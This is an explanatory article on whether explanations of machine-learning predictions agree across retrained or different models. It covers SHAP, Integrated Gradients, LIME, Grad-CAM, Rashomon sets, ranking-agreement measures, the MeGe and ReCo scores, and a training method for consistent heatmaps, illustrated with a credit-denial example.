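# Consistency of explanations across machine-learning models

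## What it means for explanations to agree across models

An explanation of a machine-learning prediction usually scores each input by how much it contributed to the result. Cross-model consistency, which some papers call stability, is the degree to which those scores agree when two models built for the same task process the same inputs. Researchers study it because two models can be equally accurate, and can even make the same decision about the same person, while their explanations attribute the decision to different inputs.

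Consumer lending provides an example. Under the official interpretation of the credit rules of the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for turning an applicant down. If the lender uses a scoring system, those reasons must relate only to factors it actually scored, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that lenders also routinely retrain their models as the economy and borrowers' habits change. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant in March, mainly because of her heavy use of existing credit lines, and retrains its model in April. The new model is as accurate as the old one and also rejects her, but the main reason is now her number of recent credit inquiries, even though nothing in her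 file has changed. She may wonder which of the two to fix, but the lender has not necessarily made a mistake, because each letter may correctly report what the model behind it relied on.

### Attributions and the methods that produce them

An attribution is a score for how much an input feature, or a region of an image, contributed to one prediction. An explanation method is a procedure that produces attributions from a trained model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the attribution of a prediction $F(x)$ relative to a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. The baseline matters a good deal for agreement between models because an attribution compares the model's output at $x$ with its output at other inputs. Two models with the same output at $x$ can therefore have different attributions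 if their outputs differ at those other inputs.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation method SHAP on it. For a set of features $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

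where $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. In words: reveal the features one at a time, note how far the expected output moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average that movement over every possible order. The scores add up to the gap between this prediction and the model's average prediction. An exact calculation needs a number of subsets that doubles with each extra feature, so for most models the software estimates the scores from samples, filling in the "unknown" features with values from other people's records.

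Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the slope of the output along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores also add up, in this case to $F(x) - F(x')$. The two methods can still disagree, even on a very simple function. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first input is always the smaller along the straight line between these points, so Integrated Gradients credits it with the whole change in output from 0 to 1. The Shapley calculation gives each input one half, because the output rises only once both inputs have changed, and each input is the last to change in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example,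 concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does not use the model's internals. It generates random variants of the input with some words or image patches removed, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution, and they describe the original model only near that input.

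For images, an attribution drawn as a map of the regions that mattered is a heatmap. The standard way to make one for a convolutional network is Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of feature maps, or channels, each a coarse grid of activations that records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at grid cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $y^c$ for the network's raw score for class $c$. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, the average gradient of the class score over the channel's cells:

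$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the channels with those weights and keeps the positive part:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

With two channels weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with activations 2 and 4 scores 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. A cell with activations 1 and 5 scores 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, which the ReLU function replaces with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those pixels probably belong to other classes, and they found that maps made without this step sometimes highlighted more than the target object. The finished maps can be compared across models because they all lie over the same image, whereas the weights can't be compared directly because channel 17 in one network has no counterpart in another.

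### Accuracy, faithfulness and the Rashomon set

A model's accuracy is the share of unseen cases it gets right, while an explanation's faithfulness is how correctly it reports what the model relies on. A faithful explanation of an accurate model can still look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. Their explanation method, LIME, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. A more sensible-looking explanation would have been less faithful, because the classifier did rely on those words.

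Faithfulness is hard to measure because no one has an independent record of what a complicated model relies on. According to *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), established measures include deletion and insertion curves, which track the model's output as features are removed or restored in order of their importance scores. Sundararajan and colleagues object that an image with pixels removed is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's output score may drop for that reason alone.

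The existence of many equally accurate models is called the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give incompatible accounts of one killing. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term to the field in 2001 for cases where a class of functions contains many different descriptions of the data "giving about the same minimum error rate" (quoted in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, 2025). *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) notes that this makes it unclear which of the models one should try to interpret.

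The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define it for a family of models $\mathcal{F}$, a measured error $\hat{L}$, the best model $\hat{f}$ and a tolerance $\theta$:

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F},\theta) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

If the best model is wrong 20% of the time, an absolute tolerance of $\theta = 0.01$ admits every model wrong at most 21% of the time to the Rashomon set. Other papers, including *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, use a relative tolerance, and 1% would then admit only models wrong at most 20.2% of the time. Readers therefore need to know which convention a paper uses to interpret the size of its Rashomon set.

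Semenova and colleagues attribute the large number of good models to noise in the outcomes. Whether a person repays a loan, for example, depends partly on events that no application form records, so a model trained on the forms cannot predict them. They prove that random errors in the labels raise the variance of a model's measured loss, which makes overfitting more likely. Analysts who notice the overfitting switch to simpler families of models, where a larger fraction of the models performs close to the best. The researchers checked that last step on 19 datasets. They also found that good models tend to differ more in their predictions as label noise increases.

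Explanations can also disagree because the inputs are redundant. Features are collinear when they are so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of another. Suppose two measures of card debt, both rescaled to average zero, are equal for every past borrower. Model A computes risk as twice the first measure, and model B as twice the second. Both models give a risk of 3 to an applicant who stands at 1.5 on both measures, and more data of this kind could not show that either model is better. Lundberg and Lee give a short formula for SHAP on linear models, weight times distance from the average, which holds if the features are treated as independent. It assigns 3 to the first measure and 0 to the second under model A, and the reverse under model B. Each attribution is perfectly faithful to its model, but they credit different features. SHAP's original definition, which takes into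 account that knowing one measure reveals the other, assigns 1.5 to each measure under both models. The explanations then agree perfectly, but each gives half of the credit to a feature that its model ignores.

Real credit data show a similar pattern. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model on a loan-default dataset of 23 features from the credit-scoring company FICO. Boosted trees, a support vector machine, logistic regression and an additive risk model all got between 72% and 74% of test cases right. They then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much worse each model became. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by 2%. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but did not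 change that of the additive model, which depended most on the number of recent inquiries. These figures are averages over a dataset, not attributions for one applicant, but they show how the March and April letters could both be true.

This can happen even between neural networks of the same type, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off random units during training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks while varying one of these sources of chance at a time. They treat as separate questions how many near-optimal models there are, how often those models predict differently, and how often they make the same prediction on different evidence. The applicant with two letters is an example of the third,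 which they isolated by comparing attributions only where both networks predicted the same class. A larger set of good networks did not reliably mean less agreement among their attributions, so counting good models cannot replace comparing their explanations.

### Five kinds of agreement under one name

The literature uses "consistency" for several different comparisons, and a result about one of them seldom carries over to another.

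The narrowest comparison is between retrained models, which share an architecture and a dataset and differ only in training choices such as the random seed or data order. (A working lender usually adds new data as well, which is another cause of change.) A wider comparison is between model classes, such as linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks. Both count as cross-model consistency. The textbook chapter *Properties of Explanations* defines consistency this way, with a support vector machine and a linear regression as its example, but adds that the explanations ought to differ if the two models reach similar predictions from different features.

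Agreement between explanation methods is a separate matter, because it compares methods such as SHAP and LIME on the same model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the lack of such agreement the disagreement problem. Methods can disagree even on a function that simply returns the smaller of two inputs.

An explanation can also change when the model and the method stay the same, because SHAP and LIME both draw new random samples on each run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Alice, whose loan application a model rejects. In one run, the leading factors are her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run on the same trained model, they are her savings, checking account and credit history. A larger sample might reduce this variation, but it would not remove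 a real difference between two models. Comparing SHAP scores across retrained models mixes both kinds of variation. To separate them, Hwang and colleagues use one random seed for training and another for the explanation, and vary one while holding the other fixed.

The remaining sense concerns changes to the input of a single model. *Properties of Explanations* uses "stability" to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations, but the word is also used for agreement between models. Transformation consistency is the related requirement that an explanation should change as expected, or stay the same, when someone alters the input in a known way. For example, if an image shifts to the left, its heatmap should too. In 2021, Pillai and Pirsiavash published a method for training a single network to have this kind of consistency.

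*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 300 papers, defines "consistency" as the rule that identical inputs should have identical explanations. This includes implementation invariance, the requirement that two models with equal outputs for every possible input should get equal attributions. Integrated Gradients meets that requirement, but the requirement does not cover retrained networks, which usually agree on most inputs but not all. The review also describes a proposal that networks trained from different seeds should have the same explanation when they follow the same reasoning path, but it is difficult to check whether they do without already having a faithful explanation.

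SHAP's "consistency" axiom restricts how an explanation method may respond to a difference between two models, but it does not require their explanations to agree. If a feature adds at least as much to the output in the second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, then its score in the second model must not be lower. SHAP satisfies the axiom for models A and B above even when it gives them opposite attributions.

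### Measuring agreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 said the set of top features was the most critical information they relied on, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Nearly all said that raw scores from different methods were not comparable. Most measures of agreement therefore discard the raw scores and compare the features' rankings by absolute score.

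Suppose the March model ranks five features from 1 to 5: use of credit lines, recent inquiries, missed payments, length of credit history, income. The April model gives the same features, in the same order, the ranks 2, 1, 4, 5, 3. Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. With $n$ features and a difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of feature $i$, it is

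$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(1+1+1+1+4)}{5 \times 24} = 0.6$$

Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that the two attributions have in common. March's top three are credit use, inquiries and missed payments, while April's are inquiries, credit use and income. Two of the three match, so the overlap is 2/3. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two lists, which gives 2/4, or 1/2. For lists of equal length, the two measures carry the same information on different scales, so comparing a Jaccard figure from one paper directly with an overlap figure from another can suggest a difference that does not exist.

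Other April rankings show what these numbers do not measure. The table also gives rank-biased overlap, which Hwang and colleagues use. This measure averages the overlap at every list length from one to five, with more weight on the shorter lists.

| April ranks | Main reason unchanged? | Rank correlation | Top-3 overlap | Jaccard | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 4, 5, 3 | No | 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.73 |
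| 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | No | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 1, 2, 5, 4, 3 | Yes | 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.93 |

Rank correlation is the same in every row because it counts a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as a swap at the top, while an applicant cares mostly about the top. Top-3 overlap ignores order within the top three, so it is perfect in the second row even though the main reason has dropped to third place. Overlap also depends on the choice of k. For the first row, it is 0 at k = 1, 1 at k = 2 and 2/3 at k = 3. Rank-biased overlap does pick out the row in which the applicant would get the same main reason.

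Short lists can also agree by chance. Two unrelated rankings of five features share 3/5 of their top three on average, so an overlap of 2/3 is barely better than chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five features, 21 have a rank correlation of 0.6 or more with any given order. Krishna and colleagues set k at 5 for a dataset with seven features, where unrelated rankings would overlap by 71% on average. Hwang and colleagues compare each measure with its value for randomized rankings, which seems the right precaution whenever there are few features.

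All of these measures ignore sign and size. One of the data scientists in the interviews had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. A ranking by absolute size would show no difference between the two, and Krishna and colleagues propose a separate measure of sign agreement for such cases. If the top two features score 0.31 and 0.30, a trivial change can swap them, and the ranking then shows a new main reason. An alternative is to measure the straight-line distance between the two sets of scores, but Hwang and colleagues found that this distance can be small even when the leading features change. For heatmaps, the top ten pixels of a photograph have no useful meaning on their own, so researchers either correlate the ranks of all the pixels or group them into patches first. These two methods can give very different figures for the same pair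 of heatmaps.

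## The case for requiring retrained models to give the same explanation

The simplest response to the applicant with two letters is that she should have received the same reason twice. On this view, if two models share a design, a dataset and a level of accuracy, and both reject her, their explanations should agree. If they do not, nobody should act on either explanation until someone has found the cause. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, make agreement a condition of trust. They write that a model's explanations "can be trusted when they are algorithmically stable", which means that removing a few images from the training data barely changes them.

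### Where the requirement comes from

The idea is older than today's attribution methods. In the 1990s many researchers tried to make neural networks understandable by extracting if-then rules from them. In a 1995 taxonomy of this work, Andrews and colleagues judged extracted rules on accuracy, fidelity to the network, consistency and comprehensibility (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, 2023). Rules counted as consistent if those extracted after different training sessions classified the test examples the same way (*Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, 2019).

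That definition compares decisions, not the reasons for them. One training run might produce the rule "refuse anyone who uses more than 80% of their credit", and another "refuse anyone with more than six recent inquiries". If both rules happen to refuse the same test applicants, they are consistent in the 1995 sense, even though the refusal letters would give different reasons.

In 2018, Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec published a list of desirable properties that keeps most of the older headings but compares the explanations themselves. The chapter *Properties of Explanations* takes its definition of consistency from that list and treats agreement as desirable only if the models rely on similar relationships.

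The proposal about random seeds that Nauta and colleagues credit to Atanasova and colleagues similarly applies only to networks that follow the same reasoning path. If two such networks get different explanations, the explanation method is at fault, because it has described the same reasoning in two ways. Without this condition, the fault may lie with the models, and the developer has to change how they are trained or chosen. People who want retrained models to agree in every case want the requirement without this condition.

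Few researchers had measured either version by 2020. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 361 papers and list two that tested consistency quantitatively. Tseng and colleagues compared attributions across random initializations of a model. Fernando and colleagues varied the baseline of one explanation method rather than comparing models.

### Arguments for agreement

One argument starts from the random seed, a number that sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. It contains no information about borrowers, tumours or anything else the model is supposed to predict. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) illustrates its influence with a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points. Neural networks that differed only in their seed performed about equally well on test data, but the gradients that served as their explanations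 pointed in different directions. Write $\phi(x; D, s)$ for the attribution that input $x$ gets from a model trained on data $D$ with seed $s$. It splits into two parts:

$$\phi(x; D, s) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\phi(x; D, s)\big] + \Big(\phi(x; D, s) - \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\phi(x; D, s)\big]\Big)$$

A feature's attribution in one trained model has two parts. The first is the average over all seeds, which depends only on the data and the training procedure. The second is the difference from that average caused by the model's particular seed. If credit use scores 0.30 under half of the seeds and 0.10 under the other half, the average is 0.20, and the 0.10 difference in either direction carries no information about borrowers. An analyst who reads one model's attribution as a finding about credit risk would be counting this random difference as part of the finding.

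This argument is strong when the explanation is supposed to teach someone about the world, as when a medical researcher looks for signs of a disease. It is weaker for the rejected applicant. The seed helped produce the model that rejected her, so an attribution that depends on the seed can still explain that rejection correctly, while the average may not describe any model that anyone has used.

Another argument is about what people expect. A customer who gets a different reason in April will probably assume that something in her file has changed, because she cannot see that the lender retrained its model. If she spent the month paying down her credit lines because of the March letter, she may also feel misled. The argument is strongest when the lender retrained on the same data. If new data show that borrowers now behave differently, it may be right to give her a different reason. Comparing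 attributions cannot settle the argument in either case, because it depends on how people interpret the explanations.

Disagreement may also indicate that models have picked up accidental correlations. An online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, a German research centre for AI, describes comparing models trained on the same data as a way to check that explanations reflect "generalizable patterns rather than model-specific artifacts". This is similar to repeating an experiment, since a real pattern in the data should be available to every training run, while a quirk of one run should disappear in the next.

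For some explanation methods there is a stricter version of this argument. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, describes a method called EXPLAIN, which scores a feature by how far the predicted probability of a class falls when the feature's value is hidden:

$$p(y \mid x) - p_{S \setminus \{i\}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the full set of features and $i$ is the hidden one. In his example, the class is 1 if an odd number of three yes-or-no features are "yes" and 0 otherwise. A fourth feature is irrelevant. A perfect model gives the right class a probability of 1. Hiding any of the three relevant features reduces that to 0.5, because the model can then only guess, so each scores 0.5. Hiding the fourth changes nothing, so it scores 0.

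Every perfect model of this problem would get those scores, whatever its internal design, because EXPLAIN uses only the model's outputs. If two models get different scores for the same input, their outputs must differ somewhere, so at least one of them must be wrong. Robnik-Šikonja also reports that more accurate models gave better explanations in earlier experiments, which fits the idea that explanations converge as models become more accurate.

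The proof is less useful for real data. An accuracy of 73% already shows that a credit model is imperfect, and the error revealed by a disagreement may be on inputs that never matter. The two models that used different measures of card debt give different outputs only for people whose two measures differ, and the past borrowers included no such people. Robnik-Šikonja himself draws a narrower conclusion than the case for agreement requires. He writes that because true causal relationships are usually hidden, only explanations of a particular model's predictions are of practical importance.

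### Measuring agreement on held-out images

Fel and colleagues proposed two scores based on the case for agreement. The scores draw on the theory of algorithmic stability, which studies how much a trained model changes when one example is removed from its training data. If a model trained without a particular photograph of a panda bases its decision on the same black eye patches as a model trained with it, the explanation probably reflects something general about pandas rather than a memory of that photograph.

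The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the dataset into $k$ equal parts, or folds, and train $k$ models of similar accuracy, each on all the folds but one. With five folds, any two models share three quarters of their training data.
2. Take an image $x$ from fold $i$. Model $i$ did not see it in training, while every other model $j$ did. Produce a heatmap of $x$ from model $i$ and another from model $j$.
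3. Measure the distance between the two heatmaps. Fel and colleagues used one minus the absolute value of the rank correlation between their pixels.
4. If both models classified the image correctly, put the distance in a set $\mathcal{S}^{=}$. If only one did, put it in a set $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$. If both were wrong, discard it.

Mean generalizability, or MeGe, uses only the images that both models got right. With $\bar{\delta}$ for the average of the distances in $\mathcal{S}^{=}$, it is

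$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \bar{\delta}}$$

It equals 1 when all the paired heatmaps are identical and falls as they move apart.

Relative consistency, or ReCo, asks whether the distances in $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ are smaller than those in $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$. It looks for the threshold $\gamma$ that best separates the two sets:

$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma}\; \mathrm{TPR}(\gamma) + \mathrm{TNR}(\gamma) - 1$$

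TPR and TNR stand for the true positive rate and the true negative rate, but Fel and colleagues define them unusually. Their TPR is the share of distances at or below the threshold that come from $\mathcal{S}^{=}$, and their TNR is the share of distances above it that come from $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means that the distances can't be used to tell whether both models were right.

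Suppose $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ contains the distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ contains 0.15, 0.35, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean of the first set is 0.25, so MeGe is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The best threshold is 0.4. Four of the six distances at or below it come from $\mathcal{S}^{=}$, and both distances above it come from $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$, so ReCo is 4/6 + 2/2 − 1 = 0.67. The usual definitions of the two rates divide by the size of each set and would give 0.5.

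ReCo penalises explanation methods that score well on MeGe even though their heatmaps contain no information about the model. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image, for example, would give the same explanation for every model. All the distances would be zero and MeGe would be a perfect 1, but ReCo would be no better than chance, because no threshold can separate two sets of zeros. As Fel and colleagues put it, "the same explanation cannot account for two different outcomes". This is a risk in practice. Nauta and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues showing that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which depends on the image and not on the model.

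However, requiring different explanations whenever models disagree is sometimes too strict. Two models may both rely on an animal's face, but one may classify the animal as a cat and the other as a dog. Their heatmaps should then match, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is, not how the model used it. Fel and colleagues make the same point about comparisons between images, where the same pixel locations can matter because of different visual features. Two nearly identical models can also give predictions on opposite sides of a decision boundary, with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and ReCo would penalize their nearly identical heatmaps.

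#### Results for seven explanation methods

Fel and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on four image datasets: 50 classes from ImageNet, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the satellite images of EuroSAT and the greyscale clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. The models were residual networks, a standard design for image classification, and their average accuracy ranged from 78% on CIFAR-10 to 95% on EuroSAT.

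Fel and colleagues first checked that the scores respond to damage. They added random noise to 5%, 10% or 30% of a network's layers, or trained networks on data with the same shares of wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased. A standard faithfulness score hardly changed, which makes sense because an explanation can be an accurate account of a bad model's reasoning. They conclude that faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. The test shows that the two kinds of score measure different things, but not that a model with a high MeGe has learned something true.

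The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for ordinary residual networks and for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the attribution of a group of pixels and the drop in the model's output when those pixels are blanked out.

| Explanation method | Faithfulness, ordinary | MeGe, ordinary | MeGe, 1-Lipschitz | ReCo, ordinary | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
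|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Saliency | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Fel and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, and RISE overall, although the order changes with the dataset. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the class score changes. On ImageNet they prefer RISE, which scored 0.66 on MeGe and 0.59 on ReCo. All three methods produce coarse maps and enlarge them to the size of the image, and two models may match more easily on a coarse map than pixel by pixel.

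Saliency uses the gradient of the class score at each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages that gradient over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input have higher MeGe scores than either of them on the ordinary networks, but lower ReCo scores. Fel and colleagues attribute the higher MeGe scores to both methods multiplying the gradient by the pixel values. Those values are the same for every model, so the heatmaps agree partly because they contain the same image.

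The MeGe scores need some caution. The stated distance cannot exceed 1, so MeGe should never fall below 0.5, but the table contains scores of 0.45 and 0.46. The published scores must involve some other scaling, so readers cannot convert them back into rank correlations. Because the distance uses the absolute value of the correlation, a heatmap and its exact reverse count as identical.

Switching to 1-Lipschitz networks raised both scores for every method except Grad-CAM++, with similar accuracy. SmoothGrad's ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90. Fel and colleagues infer that developers can improve explanations by choosing better models as well as better explanation methods. The 1-Lipschitz networks' bounded gradients are a plausible cause of the improvement, since they keep the output from changing sharply between similar inputs. However, the comparison does not isolate their effect, because the 1-Lipschitz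 network was also much smaller, with three convolutional layers, than the 18-layer residual network.

Fel and colleagues treat training as deterministic and vary the data, so their scores describe what happens when some training examples are replaced. This resembles a lender's monthly update more than retraining in the narrow sense, where only the random seed changes.

### When every model learns the same shortcut

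The main weakness of the case for agreement is the inference that a reason is sound because all the models give it. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but has no real connection with it. Nauta and colleagues cite Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If nearly all the wolves in a dataset stand in snow, every model trained on it can learn that shortcut, whatever its seed. The heatmaps will agree and be faithful, but the models will fail on a wolf in a meadow.

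Dividing the data into folds does not expose the shortcut, because every fold comes from the same collection and shows wolves in snow. The models classify the held-out wolves correctly and their heatmaps match, so MeGe is high. The few photographs of huskies in snow could expose the shortcut, but all the models may mistake them for wolves. The procedure discards every image that both models get wrong, so these most informative cases may affect neither score.

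Supporters of the requirement can accept all this and still defend it as a necessary condition. Agreement would then rule out reasons that come from a single training run, and other checks would have to deal with reasons that come from biased data. Fel and colleagues use their scores this way, alongside a faithfulness score. Agreement can also make a shortcut easier to find. If the explanations for ten retrained models all highlight the snow, anyone who knows what a wolf looks like can see that the problem lies in the data. If only one did, it could be an accident of that training run, and retraining might seem to fix it.

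Supporters can also extend the comparison to models trained on data from another source. A model trained on wolves photographed in summer cannot rely on snow, so its heatmaps would differ from the first group's and reveal the shortcut. This keeps the logic of the original argument, but the comparison requires a second dataset without the same bias. A bank that has repayment records only for people it approved may have no such data.

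## The Pillai and Pirsiavash method of training for consistent heatmaps

A developer can try to train the network to rely less on snow instead of looking for photographs of wolves without snow. Pillai and Pirsiavash (2021), in *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations*, proposed a training method of this kind for image classifiers. They observed that heatmaps often highlight things people consider irrelevant, and gave two possible causes. The explanation method may misrepresent what the network relied on, or the network may rely on the wrong evidence. In their example, a network trained to recognise fish may learn to detect a hand if a person is holding the fish in most of the training photographs. A heatmap that highlights the hand is then faithful, and a better explanation method would highlight it too.

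*Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* (Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2021) shows a real example of this problem, in which an ordinary network's heatmap for "tench", a freshwater fish, covers the person in the photograph as well as the fish.

Many researchers were already working on better explanation methods, so Pillai and Pirsiavash left Grad-CAM unchanged and trained the network differently. Earlier researchers had also changed the training, using hand-drawn masks to penalise a network when its explanations fell outside the relevant area. Pillai and Pirsiavash objected that masks are expensive to draw, and that a mask of the whole object may be too strict, because a network can reasonably recognise a dog by its head alone. They wanted a training signal that needed only the ordinary class labels.

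### The training step

Their solution is to change an image in a way that should have a known effect on its heatmap. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the procedure is:

1. Pick three distractors at random from the training images with other labels.
2. Place the four images in random cells of a 2×2 grid. Each image keeps its size of 224×224 pixels, so the composite $c$ measures 448×448.
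3. Compute the Grad-CAM heatmap for class $y$ on the original image alone, and scale it to add up to 1. Call it $g^y_x$.
4. Build a target heatmap $\tilde g^y_c$ for the composite by putting $g^y_x$ in the original image's cell and zeros in the other three.
5. Compute the heatmap for class $y$ on the composite, scale it in the same way, and call it $g^y_c$. Penalise the network for any difference between this heatmap and the target.

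If the original image shows a keyboard, for example, the heatmap for "keyboard" should be the same whether the keyboard appears alone or beside three unrelated pictures. The full training objective is

$$\min_f \Big(\ell_{ce}(f,x,y) + \lambda\,\big|g^y_c - \tilde g^y_c\big|_1\Big)$$

The term $\ell_{ce}$ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The other term is the L1 difference, which is the absolute difference between the two heatmaps summed over all positions. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the L1 term. Pillai and Pirsiavash used 25 for ImageNet and 1 for MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes that usually contain several kinds of object.

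A short calculation shows how strong the penalty is. Suppose a share $q$ of the composite's heat falls on the distractors. The target has no heat there, so the three distractor cells add $q$ to the difference. In the remaining cell the target has a total of 1 and the composite's heatmap only $1-q$, which adds at least another $q$:

$$\big|g^y_c - \tilde g^y_c\big|_1 \ge q + \big(1-(1-q)\big) = 2q$$

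An ordinary ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers, puts about 24% of its heat on distractors, which gives a penalty of at least 0.48. After training with the penalty, the share is about 8% and the penalty is at least 0.16. Multiplying by $\lambda = 25$ raises these minimums to 12 and 4. By comparison, a network that gave ImageNet's 1,000 classes equal probabilities would have a cross-entropy of 6.9, so the penalty is a large part of the objective.

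The penalty can exceed $2q$ if heat also moves within the original image's cell. Suppose the heatmap of a dog on its own has 0.7 on the head, 0.2 on the back and 0.1 on the legs. If the composite's heatmap has 0.5, 0.2 and 0.06 in those places and 0.24 on the distractors, the difference is 0.2 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.48, which is the minimum, $2q$. If it has 0.3, 0.2 and 0.26 instead, with the same 0.24 on the distractors, the difference is 0.4 + 0 + 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.80.

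Training on this penalty requires second derivatives. Grad-CAM computes its heatmap using the derivative of the class score with respect to the network's activations, and reducing the penalty by gradient descent requires differentiating that heatmap with respect to the network's weights. Libraries such as PyTorch do this automatically, but it uses extra memory and time.

### Which kinds of context the penalty discourages

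The target is the network's own heatmap of the original image. If that heatmap highlights the hand holding the fish, the target does too, so the penalty doesn't directly discourage this. The distractors discourage it indirectly. For example, if one of them is a picture of a harpist and the heatmap for "fish" highlights her hands, the penalty rises. A convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere in an image, so learning to respond less to the harpist's hands should also make it respond less to the angler's.

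The method therefore works best against context that also appears with other classes, as hands do. Some context appears with only one class. If a dataset contained only wolves in snow and huskies on grass, the distractors for a wolf would all be huskies on grass, so the network could keep relying on snow and still match its target perfectly.

The method also assumes that the distractors do not contain the original class. ImageNet gives each picture one label, so a distractor labelled "desk" may well also show a keyboard. If "keyboard" is the original class, the penalty would then discourage a correct response. MS-COCO lists several objects per picture, which makes this problem easier to avoid. The code released with *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations* (2021) randomly selects one of the objects in a picture as the class to explain, and takes the distractors from a list of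 pictures without that object.

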